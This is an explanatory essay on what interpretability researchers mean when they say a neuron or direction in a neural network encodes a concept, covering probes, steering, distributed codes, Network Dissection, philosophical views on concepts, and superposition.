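# What it means for a neural network to represent a concept

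## What is claimed when a neuron or direction is said to encode a concept

Artificial neural networks learn from examples, so nobody writes down the rules they use to tell a dog from a cat or pick the next word of a sentence. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, but the numbers come without labels explaining what they do. Interpretability researchers try to work this out. They typically link some part of a network to a concept, such as a neuron that encodes "dog" or a pattern of activity that encodes "sameness". "Concept" is a loose word here. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different contexts, and allows for concepts that have no human name. Researchers use such findings to explain a network's behaviour and sometimes to change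 it, but they disagree about what it means to say that part of a network encodes a concept.

Take a recent example. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from their own company, Anthropic. They extracted one internal pattern for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "desperate", and concluded that these patterns "encode the broad concept of a particular emotion". For the pattern that goes with "afraid", this could mean at least four things:

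1. The pattern is active when the text in front of the model involves fear.
2. Someone who sees only the model's internal numbers can tell from them whether the text involves fear.
3. The pattern causes fearful behaviour in the model.
4. The pattern stands for fear, in something like the way the word "fear" does.

A pattern can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Seeing how takes a little machinery.

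### Activations, directions, probes and interventions

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights fixed in training, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeats this calculation for each one, so the same neuron has a separate activation at every position in a text. Wilam points out in *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) that an activation is a continuous value rather than a yes or no, and that two texts containing the same concept will give different values because they differ in other ways.

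Researchers often study the list of activations across a whole layer instead of any single neuron. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, gives a reason that holds for simple layered networks: each layer is a bottleneck, so its activations determine all the information available to later layers. A direction assigns a weight to each neuron in the layer. Its value for an input is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

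One can also write along a direction by adding to the list. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with lists of two numbers. If the network's code for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3], its code for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], and concepts combine by addition, then the list for "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5].

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the activations. Training a linear probe, the most common kind, means searching for a good direction. For example, researchers collect activations for many texts, label each text as involving fear or not, and find the weights whose weighted sum of the activations best separates the two groups. In an intervention, researchers instead set an internal activation to a chosen value partway through a calculation, let the rest of the network run, and observe the output. Steering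 is an intervention that adds a multiple of a direction to a layer's activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the two operations. If *h* is a layer's list of activations and *w* is a direction, probing computes the weighted sum *w*·*h*, while steering adds *a*‖*h*‖*w* to *h*, where ‖*h*‖ is the overall magnitude of *h* and *a* is the chosen strength.

### The evidence behind one claim

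To find the direction for "afraid", Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write twelve short stories on each of 100 topics, all with a character who feels afraid. They averaged the activations over these stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed the components that accounted for half the variation in activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, because content unrelated to emotion had sometimes affected the readings.

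The researchers tested whether these directions became active on the right texts. They ran the model over a large collection of other documents and pulled out the passages that activated each direction most strongly, which did illustrate the corresponding emotion. They also wrote messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, somebody is breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. Just before the model replied to each message, its activations lined up with the direction for the implied emotion, so an observer could have identified the emotion from those activations.

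To test cause and effect, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Formatting data into tables scored 1374, and being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, about a fifth of the gap between those two activities, while adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

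Sofroniew and colleagues infer that a direction *stands for* an emotion because it is active in a wide range of contexts, but none of these experiments measures whether it does. They concede that their directions probably still reflect some incidental features of the stories.

The inference needs care because a neuron or direction can have one of the measurable properties without the others. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a model that refuses harmful requests. A probe may predict refusal from some layer's activations. This shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but Joshi and colleagues deny that it shows the model represents refusal there, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusals. Suppose that a researcher then changes the activations and the model refuses more often. The change has an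 effect under the conditions of the test, but the researcher may still not have found *the* refusal mechanism. The direction that best predicts a concept is also not always the one that best changes the model. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* explains, a probe can do well by exploiting variation that merely correlates with the concept. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) makes the general point that a model need not use a variable that somebody can decode from it.

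A single neuron can have two different labels. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines a neuron that matters when a model has to name the capital of a city's state, such as Austin for Dallas. The neuron's own description is based on its input, the word "is" in text about state capitals, while the cluster of neurons it belongs to is labeled by its output, "say a capital". Steering this one neuron could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state ("Austin" to "Texas") in a majority of the examples, which is good evidence for the output label but little evidence about the input label.

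### Local and distributed codes

So far the examples have treated a neuron and a direction as interchangeable places to look for a concept. Whether they are depends on how the network spreads its concepts over its neurons. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, drew the classic contrast. In a local code, each concept has one neuron to itself. In a distributed code, each concept is a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Here are four neurons, A to D, and four objects, under one code of each kind (1 means active, 0 means silent):

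| Object | Local code: A B C D | Distributed code: A B C D |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| cat | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| car | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| truck | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 |

Under the local code, "neuron A encodes dog" is about as clear as such a claim can be. Under the distributed code, neuron A is active for dogs and cars, and no neuron is active only for dogs. But the direction A + B still distinguishes dogs, with a value of 2 for a dog, 1 for a car or truck, and 0 for a cat.

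In the local code, the direction A + B reads off "animal", giving 1 for dog and cat and 0 for the vehicles. No direction can do this in the distributed code. For any choice of weights, the values for dog and cat add up to the sum of all four weights, and so do the values for car and truck, so the two animals can never both score above the two vehicles. The four patterns differ, so the information is present, but a linear probe can't recover it. Another drawback of distributed codes is that if a dog and a cat appear together and their patterns combine, all four neurons are active, exactly as they would be for a car and a truck. The advantage is capacity, since four on-off neurons can form sixteen patterns, while a strictly local code can use them to represent only four concepts.

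Probes can also be misleading when the code is local. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, imagines a network with one neuron for every combination of shape and colour. A linear probe for "red" would succeed, but only because the probe itself adds up the red-circle neuron, the red-square neuron and so on. Olah thinks it wrong to say that this network has a "red" feature, and the same goes for "animal" in the left-hand column of the table.

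Elhage, Hume and colleagues remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that it would be convenient if real networks used local codes. In their ideal image classifier, each neuron fires for one specific visual feature, such as the colour red. According to Bau, some neurons in real networks do seem to encode specific concepts, but many others have no clear meaning that anyone can state. This is why researchers are interested in directions.

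### Two senses of "level of abstraction"

"Animal" is a more general concept than "mammal", which is more general than "dog". Hinton and colleagues describe how a distributed code could hold such a hierarchy. The patterns for all apes might share one part, which would represent the type, and differ in the rest, which would distinguish chimpanzees from gorillas. In such a code, smaller sets of neurons encode more general types.

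"Levels of abstraction" can also mean how coarsely we describe the system itself. The standard scheme comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, and *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a cash register. At the computational level, the machine adds. At the algorithmic level, it holds the amounts in some notation, such as decimal, and adds them digit by digit from the right, carrying as needed. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits perform these steps. Different algorithms can add, and the same algorithm can run on different hardware.

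*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models, placing the study of artificial neurons at the implementation level and the question of which representations and processes a model uses at the algorithmic level. On this division, a claim about a neuron starts at the implementation level, but saying that the neuron "encodes" a concept also makes a claim about representation, which belongs to the algorithmic level.

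A claim can specify its level of description but not its level of generality, or the reverse. He and colleagues' example of an implementation-level claim is that a certain set of neurons encodes the number of a sentence's subject (singular or plural). This leaves the level of generality open, because the neurons might track number only for grammatical subjects, or for any noun, or they might respond to the idea of several things, however the sentence expresses it. In the emotion claim, "broad concept" commits Sofroniew and colleagues to a high level of generality, fear as such rather than fear of burglars, but leaves open whether "fear" is also a variable in some algorithm that the model runs or only a convenient name for a direction.

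### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that brings the philosophy of cognitive science to interpretability, collects uses of the word from two influential papers, one of them by Elhage and colleagues. Sometimes a feature is something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes it is something in the picture, such as a dog's snout. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the physical or mathematical state that does the representing, from the content, which is what that state represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the land they depict is the content. For the emotion claim, the vehicle is a direction in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the content, if the claim is right, is fear.

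Researchers can point to a vehicle, such as a neuron or direction, but its content is harder to identify because the same measurements usually fit several candidates. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The emotion study provides an example. The direction for "loving" was active on all twelve messages that implied an emotion, including those about a burglary and a colleague's theft of credit. Sofroniew and colleagues connect this with the model's tendency to give empathetic replies. The direction's content could therefore be "this text is about love" or "a warm reply comes next".

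What someone says about content also decides whether a network can be wrong. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, discuss people who see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose that a brain area is active for faces and for outlets alike. If its content is whatever it correlates with, then it represents "face or outlet" and has made no mistake. If its content is "face", the outlet is an error. Baker and colleagues sort notions of representation by whether a state must merely carry information, or must carry it in a usable form, or must actually play a part in behaviour. (They number these Levels 1 to 3, which has nothing to do with generality or with Marr.)

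What would make it true that a neuron or direction has the content X, and does the answer depend on a level the researcher chooses?

A deflationary view treats "this direction encodes fear" as shorthand for the range of inputs that activate the direction and how often each kind occurs. A second view holds that training gives a network its own set of meaningful directions, and that a concept claim is true when it correctly names one of them. Researchers try to recover these directions with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are models that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. A third view ties the claim to a simpler algorithm that describes the whole computation, so "encodes fear" is incomplete until someone specifies which variable of which algorithm the direction realises. Causal abstraction is the formal version of this idea. Many philosophers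 hold that a state is about fear only if the rest of the system relies on it as information about fear. A fifth view, with roots in Hinton and colleagues' chapter, is that labels such as "fear" can only approximately describe distributed activity.

Some of this disagreement is about words, but experiments can investigate two parts of it. One is whether claims that a neuron or direction encodes a concept remain true on inputs that nobody tested. The other is whether the features that researchers find in networks all have the same level of generality.

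## The view that a unit's concept is the range of inputs that activate it

On the deflationary view, "the unit encodes dog" is shorthand for which inputs activate the unit and how common each kind is among them. To measure this, researchers run every input in a dataset through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and choose a threshold above which the unit counts as active.

To put this formally, let *p*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in the dataset, *u*(*x*) the unit's activation on it, and *t* the threshold. The claim is about the unit's input distribution:

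P(*x* | *u*(*x*) > *t*) = *p*(*x*) / P(*u* > *t*) if *u*(*x*) > *t*, and 0 otherwise.

If all inputs are equally likely and the unit is active on 99 of them, then, given that the unit is active, each of those 99 has probability 1/99 and every other input has probability 0. Adding up the probabilities of the dog pictures gives the share of those 99 inputs that are dog pictures. P(*u* > *t*) is the probability that the unit is active.

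The main advantage of this view is that researchers who describe a unit this way assert only what they measured. They don't claim that the unit causes anything, that later layers rely on it, or that "dog" is one of the network's own categories. Anyone with the same network, dataset and threshold can check the result. Researchers also don't have to choose a level of generality, because the distribution is the same whether the inputs are later described as dogs, pets or mammals. The view also covers units that are active on unrelated things, since a unit's input distribution can include all of them.

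Few researchers hold this view in its pure form, but Mu and Andreas (2020) come close in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They consider a description a good explanation of a neuron if it picks out the same inputs that activate the neuron. They also warn that such explanations are not causal proof that a model encodes a concept. Their method extends an earlier one, Network Dissection, and both illustrate how researchers choose a word to describe a set of inputs.

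### From active inputs to labels

Both methods began with convolutional image networks, in which a unit applies one small filter at every position in the picture and so produces a grid of activations. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared these grids with regions that people had labelled.

They began by merging several labelled image collections into one dataset, called Broden. Its labels cover 468 kinds of scene, 584 kinds of object, 234 kinds of part and eleven colours, as well as materials and textures. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

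They then ran the images through a network and set each unit's threshold so that its activation exceeded it at 0.5% of all positions. After enlarging the grids to the size of the labelled images, they marked the pixels where the unit was active. Finally, they scored every pairing of a unit with a concept by intersection over union (IoU), adding up pixels over the dataset:

IoU = (pixels that are active and have the label) / (pixels that are active, have the label, or both).

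A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. The score is lower if the unit is active where the concept is absent, or inactive where it is present. If *a* is the share of active pixels that have the label and *b* is the share of labelled pixels on which the unit is active, then 1/IoU = 1/*a* + 1/*b* − 1. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. They show a "dog" unit from ResNet-152 on the project's web page that scores 0.216.

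To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most strongly activated each unit in AlexNet, an early image network that they had trained to recognise places. For units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden's colour and texture labels didn't cover much of what those units responded to.

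Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units are special. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. This rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it at the next step will give the same answers. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. On the input-distribution view, each random direction has an input distribution just as each unit does, and neither is more genuine. The experiment shows that the units' distributions match human labels much more often, and the view doesn't explain why.

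A single label often fits a unit poorly. Mu and Andreas therefore searched for logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. They scored each label on its own against the unit, kept the best ten, combined each of these with further labels using AND, OR and NOT, kept the best ten again, and repeated this until the formulas contained ten labels.

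They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies scenes. The average overlap rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", which scored 0.05. Its ten-label formula included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, excluded football fields, and scored 0.17, so the neuron seems to be active for sports grounds in general.

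Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were active for at least some unrelated ones. They relied partly on their own interpretation of the algorithm's formulas. For example, they recognised the seemingly unrelated terms in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as describing a detector of vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

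Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to fool the networks. One neuron that was active for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the output "swimming hole", and when they coloured the water blue, the network output "grotto". Another network, which classified whether one sentence follows from another, had a neuron that was active when the second sentence contained "nobody". The network correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When they changed this to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", it wrongly classified the two sentences as contradictory. These predictions were about inputs that weren't in the dataset, so a claim about only the measured input distribution would have given no grounds for making them.

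Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards candidates that would have improved later. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest overlap, within the usual limits on length and form. Beam search had returned a different formula for 9% of the units in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. The gains were small, though. In the first network, the average overlap rose from 0.073 to 0.077 for the units where the two methods disagreed. The low scores must therefore come mainly from the labels, the threshold or the units themselves.

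### Measuring how selective a neuron is

Overlap compares a neuron with one label or formula at a time, so it doesn't measure whether the neuron responds to one concept *rather than others*. A "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother, would be selective in this way. Knauer and Rodner (2026) propose two measures of this selectivity in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, and neither needs an activation threshold.

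They start with mutual information, which is how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether a concept applies. For each concept, they find *p*, the fraction of neurons whose mutual information with the concept is at least as high as this neuron's. The neuron's surprisal for the concept is −log *p*, which is high when *p* is small. Its selectivity for the concept is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts.

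Knauer and Rodner tried this on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using records of emergency hospital visits, with diagnosis codes as the concepts. TabPFN has twelve layers with 192 neurons in each, so the top neuron for any concept has *p* = 1/2304 and a surprisal of 7.74. They ran four prediction tasks and picked the neuron with the best combination of the two scores in each. In the task of predicting transfer to intensive care, a neuron in the last layer had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital abnormalities. In the task of predicting hospital admission, another had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents. The results for the other two tasks were not statistically significant. Most neurons were not selective for anything, and Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells.

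Knauer and Rodner's scores are relative in two ways. Surprisal ranks a neuron against other neurons, so the top neuron for a concept gets 7.74 even if all of them carry very little information about it. Selectivity depends on the list of concepts, as they point out. If a neuron has a surprisal of 6 for one concept and 1 for each of two others, its selectivity is 6/8, or 0.75. If the researcher adds four more concepts with a surprisal of 1 each, it drops to 6/12, or 0.5, although nothing in the network has changed. Mutual information also ignores sign, so a neuron that becomes less active for transport accidents can score as high as one that becomes more active.

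### The same unit on two datasets

The choice of dataset can affect which concept a unit appears to represent. For example, a researcher might test one unit on two datasets of 1,000 pictures each, using the same threshold. The first dataset includes 100 pictures of dogs and none of wolves, while the second includes 100 of each.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Active on dogs | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
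| Active on wolves | no wolves | 80 of 100 |
| Active on other pictures | 9 of 900 | 8 of 800 |
| Share of active pictures that are dogs | 90/99 = 0.91 | 90/178 = 0.51 |
| Overlap with "dog" | 90/109 = 0.83 | 90/188 = 0.48 |
| Overlap with "dog or wolf" | 90/109 = 0.83 | 170/208 = 0.82 |

(The overlaps here count whole pictures instead of pixels. In dataset 2, the 188 consists of all 100 dogs plus the 80 wolves and 8 other pictures that activated the unit.)

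The unit behaves identically in both tests, activating on 90% of dogs and 1% of pictures that show neither a dog nor a wolf. Yet a researcher with only dataset 1 would report an excellent dog detector, while one with only dataset 2 would report a mediocre dog detector or a very good detector of dogs and wolves. On the input-distribution view these reports don't conflict, because each is true of its own dataset. They become misleading when somebody shortens them to "the unit encodes dog" and omits the dataset. Researchers have since found that some labels for real units failed on new data.

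A threshold like the one in Network Dissection would make the dependence on the dataset worse. The unit is active on 9.9% of dataset 1. If the researcher fixed that percentage rather than the activation value, only 99 pictures in dataset 2 could count as active instead of 178, and some of the dogs might be left out.

Researchers use many datasets. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) applies the search for formulas to a model trained on one set of scenes, taking its labels from Pascal-Context, which has 459, in one test and from COCO-Stuff in another. The method has also changed. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) describe a later version of Network Dissection in which a second neural network marks the regions where a concept appears, and a unit counts as active at the 1% of positions where its activation is highest. Two papers can therefore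 both report that a unit detects dogs but base this on different measurements.

### Locke, Berkeley and Hume

Long before neural networks existed, philosophers argued about whether a general concept is anything more than its particular cases. John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, held that a general word such as "triangle" stands for an abstract idea, which the mind forms by leaving out whatever distinguishes one triangle from another. He admitted that this idea is odd, because it can't be of an equilateral triangle or of one with unequal sides, and so has to be "all and none of these at once".

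George Berkeley replied that he could form no such idea. He thought that we always have some particular triangle in mind, and that it becomes general when we let it stand for all the others. David Hume agreed, and suggested that the word "triangle" brings one example to mind, along with a habit of recalling others when they are needed. Someone picturing an equilateral triangle might say that the angles of a triangle are always equal, but triangles of other shapes will then come to mind and show that this is false.

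The input-distribution view is close to Berkeley's and Hume's, since it includes only particular inputs and a word that somebody applies to them. But the habit Hume described can extend to triangles that nobody has thought of yet, while a record of which inputs activated a unit covers only those inputs. Exemplar theories in psychology also extend to new cases. They hold that a person with the concept "dog" remembers many individual dogs and classifies a new animal by its similarity to them. Without a measure of similarity, the list of pictures that activated a unit can't be used to classify a new picture.

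Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, tries to reconcile the two sides by looking at how convolutional networks work. Successive layers convert the network's representation of an example into forms that depend less and less on irrelevant variation, such as an object's position or viewing angle. He calls this process transformational abstraction. It starts from particular examples, as Berkeley and Hume wanted, and ends with something that many different examples share, as Locke wanted, without anything having to be both equilateral and not equilateral. Buckner also thinks this helps to explain how brains move from examples to abstractions and back.

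If Buckner is right, a list of the inputs that activate a unit leaves out something important, because the transformation is part of the network and determines how the unit will respond to new pictures. It doesn't follow that single units stand for human concepts such as "dog". Freiesleben (2023) notes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that Buckner makes no claim about whether they do.

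### Labels that are true of the same inputs

Two labels are coextensive if they apply to exactly the same things. "Dog" and "dog or wolf" are coextensive in dataset 1 because it contains no wolves. Any score based on the activations and labels, such as overlap or mutual information, must then be the same for both. The data therefore provide no reason to prefer one label, and a researcher who chooses "dog" has added something to the measurement, perhaps a prediction that the unit will stay inactive when the input is a wolf.

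This happens with real units. La Rosa and Gilpin discuss one for which beam search produced the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while their own algorithm gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two have the same overlap because no picture in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. The first formula implies that such a picture wouldn't activate the unit, and the second implies that it would. La Rosa and Gilpin call the second formula correct, arguing that the first suggests an exclusion that was never tested in the data. But the second also has an untested implication, so it's hard to see how the data could favor either one.

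*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) argues more generally that a set of instances doesn't settle which concept a network represents. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning. Network Dissection and similar methods identify concepts through sets of instances, which are only part of an extension, and many meanings fit the same part. He suggests that a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. He connects this with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that what people point at never fully settles what their words refer to. Räz adds that the best label on a list may still be wrong, since the right one may not be on the list (as with the vertical rails).

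More data can help with some of these cases. A picture of a wolf can distinguish "dog" from "dog or wolf", and someone could photograph a ball pit in a dining room. Räz proposes artificial datasets with labels for intermediate concepts such as body parts, and he would trust a label more if independent methods agreed on it. But some labels always apply to the same inputs. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so no picture of a triangle could show whether a unit's concept was "equilateral" or "equiangular".

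A defender of the input-distribution view can reply by dropping the name. The researcher publishes the dataset, the threshold and the inputs that activated the unit, and uses "dog", if at all, only as an abbreviation for that list. The coextension argument does not apply to this version, because it concerns how to choose between names.

Dropping the name has disadvantages, however. A name is much shorter than a list of several thousand image patches, and it lets people compare units across networks and datasets. Two lists from datasets with no pictures in common can't overlap, even if both consist entirely of dogs. Without names, Mu and Andreas would have had no reason to expect that blue water would change the network's answer. And if a unit's concept includes everything that activates it, a dog unit's activation on a wolf can't be a mistake, and neither can a face unit's activation on an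 electrical outlet that looks like a face. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

The defender could extend the distribution from the dataset to every possible input, which would cover the wolves. But nobody has measured a unit on every possible input, and the view was appealing because it was limited to what somebody had measured. There is also no obvious way to assign a probability to each possible picture, and the distribution can't be defined without those probabilities.

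### Freiesleben's two conditions

Freiesleben thinks that the range of inputs that activate a unit is only half of what matters. He starts from what concepts do. They sort things into those they apply to and those they don't, and having one enables people to perform certain tasks. A child who has learned addition can solve addition problems she has never seen. On his definition, a part U of a model represents a learned concept C if two conditions hold:

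1. **Coactivation:** U is active when the model receives instances of C.
2. **Functional role:** removing or manipulating U takes away or changes the role of C in the model's predictions.

A part that represents addition would thus be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network could no longer solve sums that it used to get right. The input distribution bears on the first condition only. (It also covers something that the first condition doesn't mention, which is how often the unit is active when C is absent.)

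Freiesleben doubts that networks always learn the concepts that humans use. He accepts that they learn some, because parts of a trained network are often useful for new tasks, which would be unlikely if the network had learned only quirks of its training data. But a change invisible to humans can make a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. He follows other researchers in thinking that networks rely partly on patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't use, such as the fine texture of sweaters, and he speculates that there are more useful concepts like these than human ones. Such concepts are a problem for anyone who wants to label every unit with a human word, but not for the pure input-distribution view, which can describe a sweater-texture unit by the inputs that activate it.

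He is more sceptical that single units represent human concepts, and his main target is Network Dissection. He notes that even the best examples it displays have an overlap of only about 30%, and that Bau and colleagues give no reason for setting the threshold at 0.04. Only a small fraction of the units in ResNet meet this threshold, and as many as 37 units match "airplane".

The scores are low partly because a unit's active area and the concept's area can differ in size. If a unit counts as active on 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 2% of them, the overlap can't exceed 0.25, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. So a unit with an overlap of 0.2 may rarely be active in the wrong place. This makes 30% a better result than it sounds, though it doesn't justify 0.04.

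The evidence on functional role comes from removing units. Feucht and Bau report that removing a single "snow" unit from a scene classifier reduced its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. Freiesleben cites a similar study in which removing a unit reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He considers these effects small and expects that removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm to ResNet's ability to recognise airplanes, though he reports no test of this. When 37 units do similar work, removing one should make little difference, whether or not the 37 together represent airplanes.

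Meeting both conditions still wouldn't settle which name is right. Freiesleben gives the example of a researcher who trains a probe on pictures of basketballs, in a dataset where nothing else is orange. The direction it finds might stand for "basketball" or for "orange". In either case, removing the direction could make the network worse at recognising basketballs, because the network may recognise them by their colour. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to test the network on pumpkins, or on basketballs of another colour.

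## The view that concepts are directions the network has learned

Many interpretability researchers would say there is a fact about whether the direction in Freiesleben's example stands for "basketball" or "orange", whatever pictures the dataset contains. On their view, the answer depends on which features, or meaningful directions, the network learned in training. Researchers have to discover how general a feature is rather than choose it, as biologists have to discover what a gene does.

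### Features as the units of a network

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) presented this view as three claims they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which carry out algorithms people can understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

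Their most detailed example is a family of units in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each unit seems to detect curves in one orientation. When the researchers generated images to activate a unit as strongly as possible, they got curves. The photographs and artificial drawings that activated it most also contained curves. As they gradually rotated a picture, one unit stopped responding and the unit for the next orientation became active.

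Olah and colleagues also looked at the weights. Each curve detector has positive weights to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and these weights are arranged along a curve. Units for circles and spirals in the next layer use the curve detectors as one would expect. The researchers also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. Evidence of this kind goes beyond a unit's input distribution because it concerns how the network builds and uses the unit. They admit that some rare second kind of input might still activate the units.

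Some features had no name until researchers found them. InceptionV1 has units that respond to fine detail on one side of an area and blur on the other, which probably helps it find the edges of objects in front of an out-of-focus background. Nobody was looking for these units, which supports the idea that researchers discover features instead of imposing them.

Other units are harder to explain. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The network's circuit for cars suggests a possible reason. One layer has a neuron that detects windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. If they are right, a researcher who looked only at single neurons in the later layer would miss a car feature.

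The claim that different networks learn the same features had less support. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four kinds of image network, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also noted that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same pictures, so a high correlation between units in two networks doesn't prove that the units detect the same thing.

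### What counts as a feature

The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which means anything that assigns one number to each input. In their later work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions:

1. A feature is any function of the input. This lets in too much. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two features, but all of them are functions of the input.
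2. A feature is a property of the input that humans can understand. This leaves out too much, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on some chemical structure that no human has thought of.
3. A feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

Elhage and colleagues wrote with the last of these definitions in mind, although they found it slightly circular and didn't want to commit to it. It also best fits the idea that levels of generality are discovered. If large networks reliably dedicate a neuron to dogs but never to dogs-or-wolves, then "dog" is a feature and "dog or wolf" isn't, whatever the dataset contains.

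Under this definition, whether a concept counts as a feature could depend on the size of the network. Suppose one network has a neuron for dogs, while a network ten times larger has a neuron for each breed and none for dogs in general. The definition includes no threshold for "sufficiently large", so we can't use it to decide whether "dog" is a feature.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The hypothesis that networks represent features as directions has two parts. Elhage and colleagues call them decomposability and linearity. Decomposability means that a layer's activations break down into features that people can understand one at a time, without knowing the values of the rest. Linearity means that the network combines the features by adding them up:

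*h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + *x*₃*W*₃ + …

Here *h* is the layer's list of activations, *W*₁ is the list of numbers that feature 1 contributes, and *x*₁ is how strongly feature 1 is present. Only this last step has to be linear, so the calculation from the pixels to "there is a dog" can be as complicated as necessary.

Elhage and colleagues argue that we should expect networks to represent features as directions. A neuron computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature in a single step if the previous layer represents that feature as a direction. Features represented in other ways would take several layers to pick out. Directions also help a network to generalise, because what it learns to do with a direction carries over to any new input whose representation contains that direction.

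Features don't have to line up with neurons, but in some layers there is reason to expect that they will. Many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to each neuron. This treats the neurons' directions differently from other directions. That difference would explain why Bau and colleagues found detectors for far fewer concepts among random directions than among AlexNet's units.

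### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles. A network can still use it for three features if it tolerates some errors. Suppose that each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and that the three directions point 120° apart:

*W*₁ = (1, 0), *W*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *W*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer computes the value along that feature's direction and applies ReLU. If feature 1 is present, it contributes 1 to its own reading and −0.5 each to the readings of features 2 and 3. The unwanted contributions to other features' readings are called interference.

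| Features present | Activations | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, ReLU removes all the interference. With two, the network recovers the right features at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel out, and the layer's activations are the same as when no features are present.

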